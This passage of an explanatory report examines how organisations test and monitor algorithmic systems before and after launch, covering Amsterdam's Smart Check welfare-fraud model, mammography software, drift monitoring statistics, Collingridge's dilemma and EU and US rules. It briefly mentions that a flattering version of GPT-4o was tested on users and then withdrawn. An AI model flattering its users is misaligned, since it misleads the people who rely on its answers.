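One can accept all of this and still object that it matters little, because ordinary checks could have found many of the documented harms. Organisations that skip such checks can't blame the limits of foresight. The liver score's designers would have found the cancer fault by running one patient through both formulas. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

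The objection is a good reason to do the ordinary checks first. It doesn't show that those checks would catch most harms, because the harms that simple checks reveal are the ones most likely to become known. Harms that need an unusual combination of causes may still be unnoticed.

The four-step argument also has a modest conclusion. Managers rarely need proof that harm is absent, but they do need to know how likely it is. Suppose that one system in five has a severe fault:

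| Share of severe faults that the analysis would find | Chance of a severe fault after a clean analysis |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

A clean result is weak evidence that a system is safe unless the analysis would have found most faults. Organisations seldom know whether it would have, because few of them compare old analyses with what later went wrong.

### What each kind of trial adds

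Between tests on old records and full use, an organisation can try a system out in stages.

| Stage | What it adds | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Accuracy and the number of alerts on current cases | How staff respond, and whether anyone benefits |
| Limited live pilot | Staff responses, workload and complaints, with few people exposed | Whether people would have done better without the system, unless some cases are handled without it |
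| Randomised trial | The difference the system makes to outcomes | Very rare harms, and effects in other places or after the trial ends |
| Staged release | Problems that appear only with more users | Harms that take longer to appear than a stage lasts |

A silent trial, in which the system's output is hidden from the doctors treating the patients, exposes nobody to the system's mistakes, but someone still has to establish the right answer in each case. If staff investigate only the cases the system flags, they can count its false alarms but not the cases it misses. If the output suggests that a patient is in danger and the doctors seem not to have noticed, whoever sees it must also decide whether to warn them.

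A live pilot can miss harms if it measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o on real users before launch, but it measured whether they liked the model. A randomised trial has the same weakness, since the researchers still have to choose the right outcome to measure.

Staged release limits how many people a fault can harm before anyone notices. Suppose a system severely harms one person in 10,000, and its developer learns of each case at once:

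| Stage | People exposed | Chance of at least one case | Average number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3 | 100,000 | almost 100% | 10 |

Suppose a system harms one in every 10,000 people it is used on. Launching it to a million people at once would harm about 100. A developer who releases it in stages, to more people each time, and stops at the first case of harm will probably stop in the second or third stage, after harming a handful of people. But if each stage lasts a month and the harm takes a year to come to light, the system will pass every stage.

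### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried several of these stages on one model. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a needless investigation harms the applicant. The city hoped to conduct fewer investigations and find wrongdoing in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

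The city took unusual care. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and gave it 15 inputs that didn't include gender, nationality or age. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted outside experts and the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

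Staff trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They then ran what amounted to a silent trial on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had a different bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

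Whether a model is biased can depend on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

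The last row shows a bias against Dutch nationals, and the other three show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the second row as its measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly between the groups. It couldn't have equalised every row. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of those people in each group, the third row would be equal, but the second would still differ, at 16% for Dutch nationals and 12% for others.

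To correct the bias, staff changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved it. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also identified applications worth investigating 20% more accurately than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, states that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

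In 2023 the city tested the corrected model in a live pilot on nearly 1,600 new applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others and women 22% more often than men.

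Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose 7% was also the true share who deserved investigation, and the two sets of cases differed in no other way. The city could then have used the label shift formula given earlier to calculate, before the pilot, that a person scoring at the model's threshold of 0.56 had only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation.

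The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, chance alone would produce a gap of 22% or more about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them, this would happen about one time in 30. The pilot also seems to have been the first test of the correction on fresh applications, and a correction fitted to one set of cases often works less well on the next.

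The Pulitzer Center's article describes caseworkers reviewing applications in parallel with the model during the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process. If it had, the city couldn't compare the two methods on the same applicants, and a change in who was applying might explain part of the result.

The city's tests missed some of the bias. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap for full-time parents. The city told the journalists that it had not checked for bias by whether applicants had children. It overlooked this harm, since it could have run the check with records it held.

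Checking every combination of characteristics would have been much harder. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model corrected for nationality might still treat migrant women unfairly. Five yes-or-no characteristics define 32 groups, so 1,600 applications would average 50 per group. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants, it would wrongly flag about five people in an average group, which is too few to detect any but extreme differences between groups.

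In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Members of the project team had wanted roughly another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found the decision to stop it hard to accept because it restored a process with biases of its own. In its live pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals too often, as the caseworkers had. The city had promised a report on bias in its human process but postponed it several times. Stopping was still reasonable because the model had not reduced investigations or improved their success rate, as it was built to do. Because the city had started small, the model's failure affected about 1,600 applications instead of several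 years' worth.

### Two generations of mammography software

American hospitals adopted an earlier kind of medical software, computer-aided detection, without such a trial. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998. In early studies, it had marked cancers well on selected mammograms.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) recount in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that use of the software followed payment more than evidence. In 2001, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Its use cost more than $400 million a year.

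Lehman's team compared 625,625 mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009:

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The software improved none of these measures. Among the 107 radiologists who used it only some of the time, sensitivity was 83% with it and 90% without it. The researchers advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. The study was not randomized, so clinics that bought the software may have differed in other ways, but the researchers adjusted for patients' age, ethnicity and time since their last mammogram.

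The laboratory tests had left out most of a radiologist's task. On the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues consider, the software would help find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists who dismiss thousands of marks are likely to dismiss some correct ones.

Sweden tested a newer AI system in a randomised trial before making it routine. In the MASAI trial, which supplied the detection figures given earlier, the software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and also marked suspicious areas. The comparison group had the usual reading by two radiologists. Final results appeared in January 2026, from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

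| | With AI | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a mammogram that seemed clear. The researchers chose them as the main outcome because finding more cancers at screening isn't enough to show a benefit, since some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. A fall in interval cancers would suggest that screening was catching dangerous ones earlier.

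The trial didn't show that AI support reduced interval cancers, because the difference could easily be chance. It was designed to show that AI support raised the rate of these cancers by no more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the 20% limit. AI support also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, so even an equal rate of interval cancers would have been useful.

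How researchers tested the two generations explains only part of the difference between them. The Swedish system also used newer technology and did a different job, and American mammograms usually have one reader while Swedish ones have two. Still, a randomised trial of the older software in the late 1990s could have shown how little it added before insurers began paying for it. MASAI tested only one approach in one country, and it hasn't shown an effect on deaths. It is also too recent to show what happens to radiologists' skills over ten years.

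### Monitoring after launch

Some harms will appear only after launch, so an organisation needs a way to notice them. A common approach is for clinicians to look at average accuracy now and then and judge whether it seems worse. Dolin and colleagues argue for formal tests with known error rates instead. They separate the question of whether the data have changed from the question of whether the model has got worse, since a change in patients may do no damage. For the second question, the organisation first sets a tolerance, τ (tau), the largest drop in performance it will accept. It raises an alarm when the evidence shows that

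performance at launch − performance now > τ

Suppose a sepsis model caught 80% of cases at launch and the hospital sets τ, the largest drop it will tolerate, at 10 percentage points, so the limit is 70%. In the next three months, 200 patients develop sepsis and the model catches 130 of them, or 65%. A model exactly at the limit would do at least this badly about 6% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level raises no alarm. If the next three months are the same, the model has caught 260 of 400 cases. A model at the limit would do at least that badly less than 2% of the time, so the test raises an alarm after six months.

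The hospital could also reverse the burden of proof and keep the model only while the evidence shows that it catches more than 70% of cases. The model in the example would then fail after three months. A model that still caught 80% would pass a check on 200 cases about 95% of the time. This policy protects patients sooner but sometimes suspends a good model. It makes sense where the old way of working is still available and safe.

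Frequent checks cause false alarms. A hospital that tests a stable model every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 95% chance in five years. Staff who have seen several false alarms may ignore a real one. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that keep the overall error rate under control however often the hospital tests. These methods can't supply missing outcome data, and the hospital still has to choose in advance which groups to test separately.

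A monitoring plan needs to track outcomes that matter to the people affected as well as accuracy, because a model can become more accurate by harming people, as in the radiotherapy example. For a benefits model, these outcomes might be needless investigations, delayed payments and debts. Where it is ethical, the plan should also include a hold-out set of cases that staff handle without the model.

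Managers should also decide before launch what result would make them stop. By the time a problem appears, people have spent years on the system and can usually find a reason to continue. The MASAI researchers set their 20% margin in the trial's protocol. Amsterdam planned to judge Smart Check on whether it was unbiased and whether it beat caseworkers. When it failed on both, the team asked for another year but didn't get it. A more exact rule would specify the measure, the limit, the number of cases and who must act.

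### Collingridge's dilemma

Monitoring helps only if the organisation can still change the system when it finds a fault. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology becomes harder to change as its harms become clear, because by then other people and institutions have come to depend on it.

Computer-aided mammography followed this course. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis that pooled ten studies and found that the software led to more women being called back for further tests, without a significant increase in cancers found. Yet by 2016, more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had such a system, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* Clinics had bought the equipment, and insurers were paying for its use.

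Developers can change software remotely, but this doesn't always avoid the dilemma, because the budgets, contracts and habits around the software are often harder to change. Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks, and OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update after four days, but these companies controlled the software and didn't have to persuade anyone else. The liver scheme's managers also had only a formula to change, yet they needed nearly three years to correct the cancer fault.

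Collingridge advised making decisions that people can easily correct, rather than relying on better forecasts. For a predictive system, this means keeping the old process running, writing an exit clause into the vendor's contract and ensuring that staff can still do the work without the system. Amsterdam could stop its pilot within months because it still had caseworkers who knew how to screen applications. Keeping an alternative ready costs money, though, and may cancel the savings that justified the system. The expense is easiest to justify in the first years, when the organisation knows least about the harms.

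### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, before selling it, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, test the system against measures chosen in advance, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most such systems. After launch, providers must collect data on how the system performs and report serious incidents. Because providers cannot list risks they do not foresee, the Act also requires them to revise their risk assessment using what they learn from monitoring.

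None of these duties for high-risk systems has practical force yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The date for systems in areas such as employment moved back by 16 months, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current timetable:

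| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

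The Act largely exempts systems already in use. A private employer's hiring model that enters service before December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. Long-deployed systems, whose harms have had the most time to build up, may therefore remain exempt for years or permanently. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave an old model unchanged when they ought to improve it.

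Two of the changes make testing easier. Organisations may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Developers of AI in products such as medical devices may also test it in real conditions before it goes on sale.

In the United States, manufacturers usually need the FDA's permission to sell software that counts as a medical device. For most AI devices, they have to show that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, which seldom requires a randomised trial. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a model, so that the manufacturer can make them without a new application each time. Some software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt from these rules if doctors can review the basis for its advice themselves.

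After launch, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days. Under quality rules in force since 2 February 2026, they must also investigate complaints and correct faults. Incident reports work well for a pump that delivers the wrong dose but badly for a model that misses slightly more cases in one group, because no doctor treating a single patient would see an incident to report. FDA guidance encourages statistically valid monitoring of performance in use, as Dolin and colleagues note, but it isn't binding, and the FDA requires a formal surveillance study only for some devices.

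### The cost of waiting

Further testing also delays a system that might be doing good. The MASAI trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than the usual reading. At that rate, a country that screened a million women a year without AI during the trial would have found about 1,400 fewer cancers each year than with it. Not all of those cancers would have been dangerous, but some women would probably have lost the chance of earlier treatment. This harm is easy to overlook because the women wouldn't know that a better test existed.

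Whether an organisation should wait before deploying a system depends on how fast it would discover a mistake. Suppose a health service believes that a new tool has an 80% chance of saving 100 lives a year and a 20% chance of causing 300 extra deaths a year. Using it at once saves an average of 20 lives a year, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. A one-year trial would show whether the tool helps, and the service would then use it only if it does, which saves an average of 80 lives a year.

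| | Average lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Wait one year for the trial | 720 |
| Launch now, and discover any harm after one year | 740 |
| Launch now, and discover any harm after five years | 500 |
| Launch now, and never discover the harm | 200 |

Launching immediately is slightly better than waiting if monitoring detects problems as quickly as the trial would, and much worse if it takes five years, roughly as long as it took with the liver score. The argument against waiting is therefore strongest for organisations that monitor well and can withdraw a system quickly, and weak for those that say launching is urgent but have no plan to measure the system's effects.

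A trial also doesn't have to keep a useful system from everyone. About half of the women in MASAI had AI support from the start.
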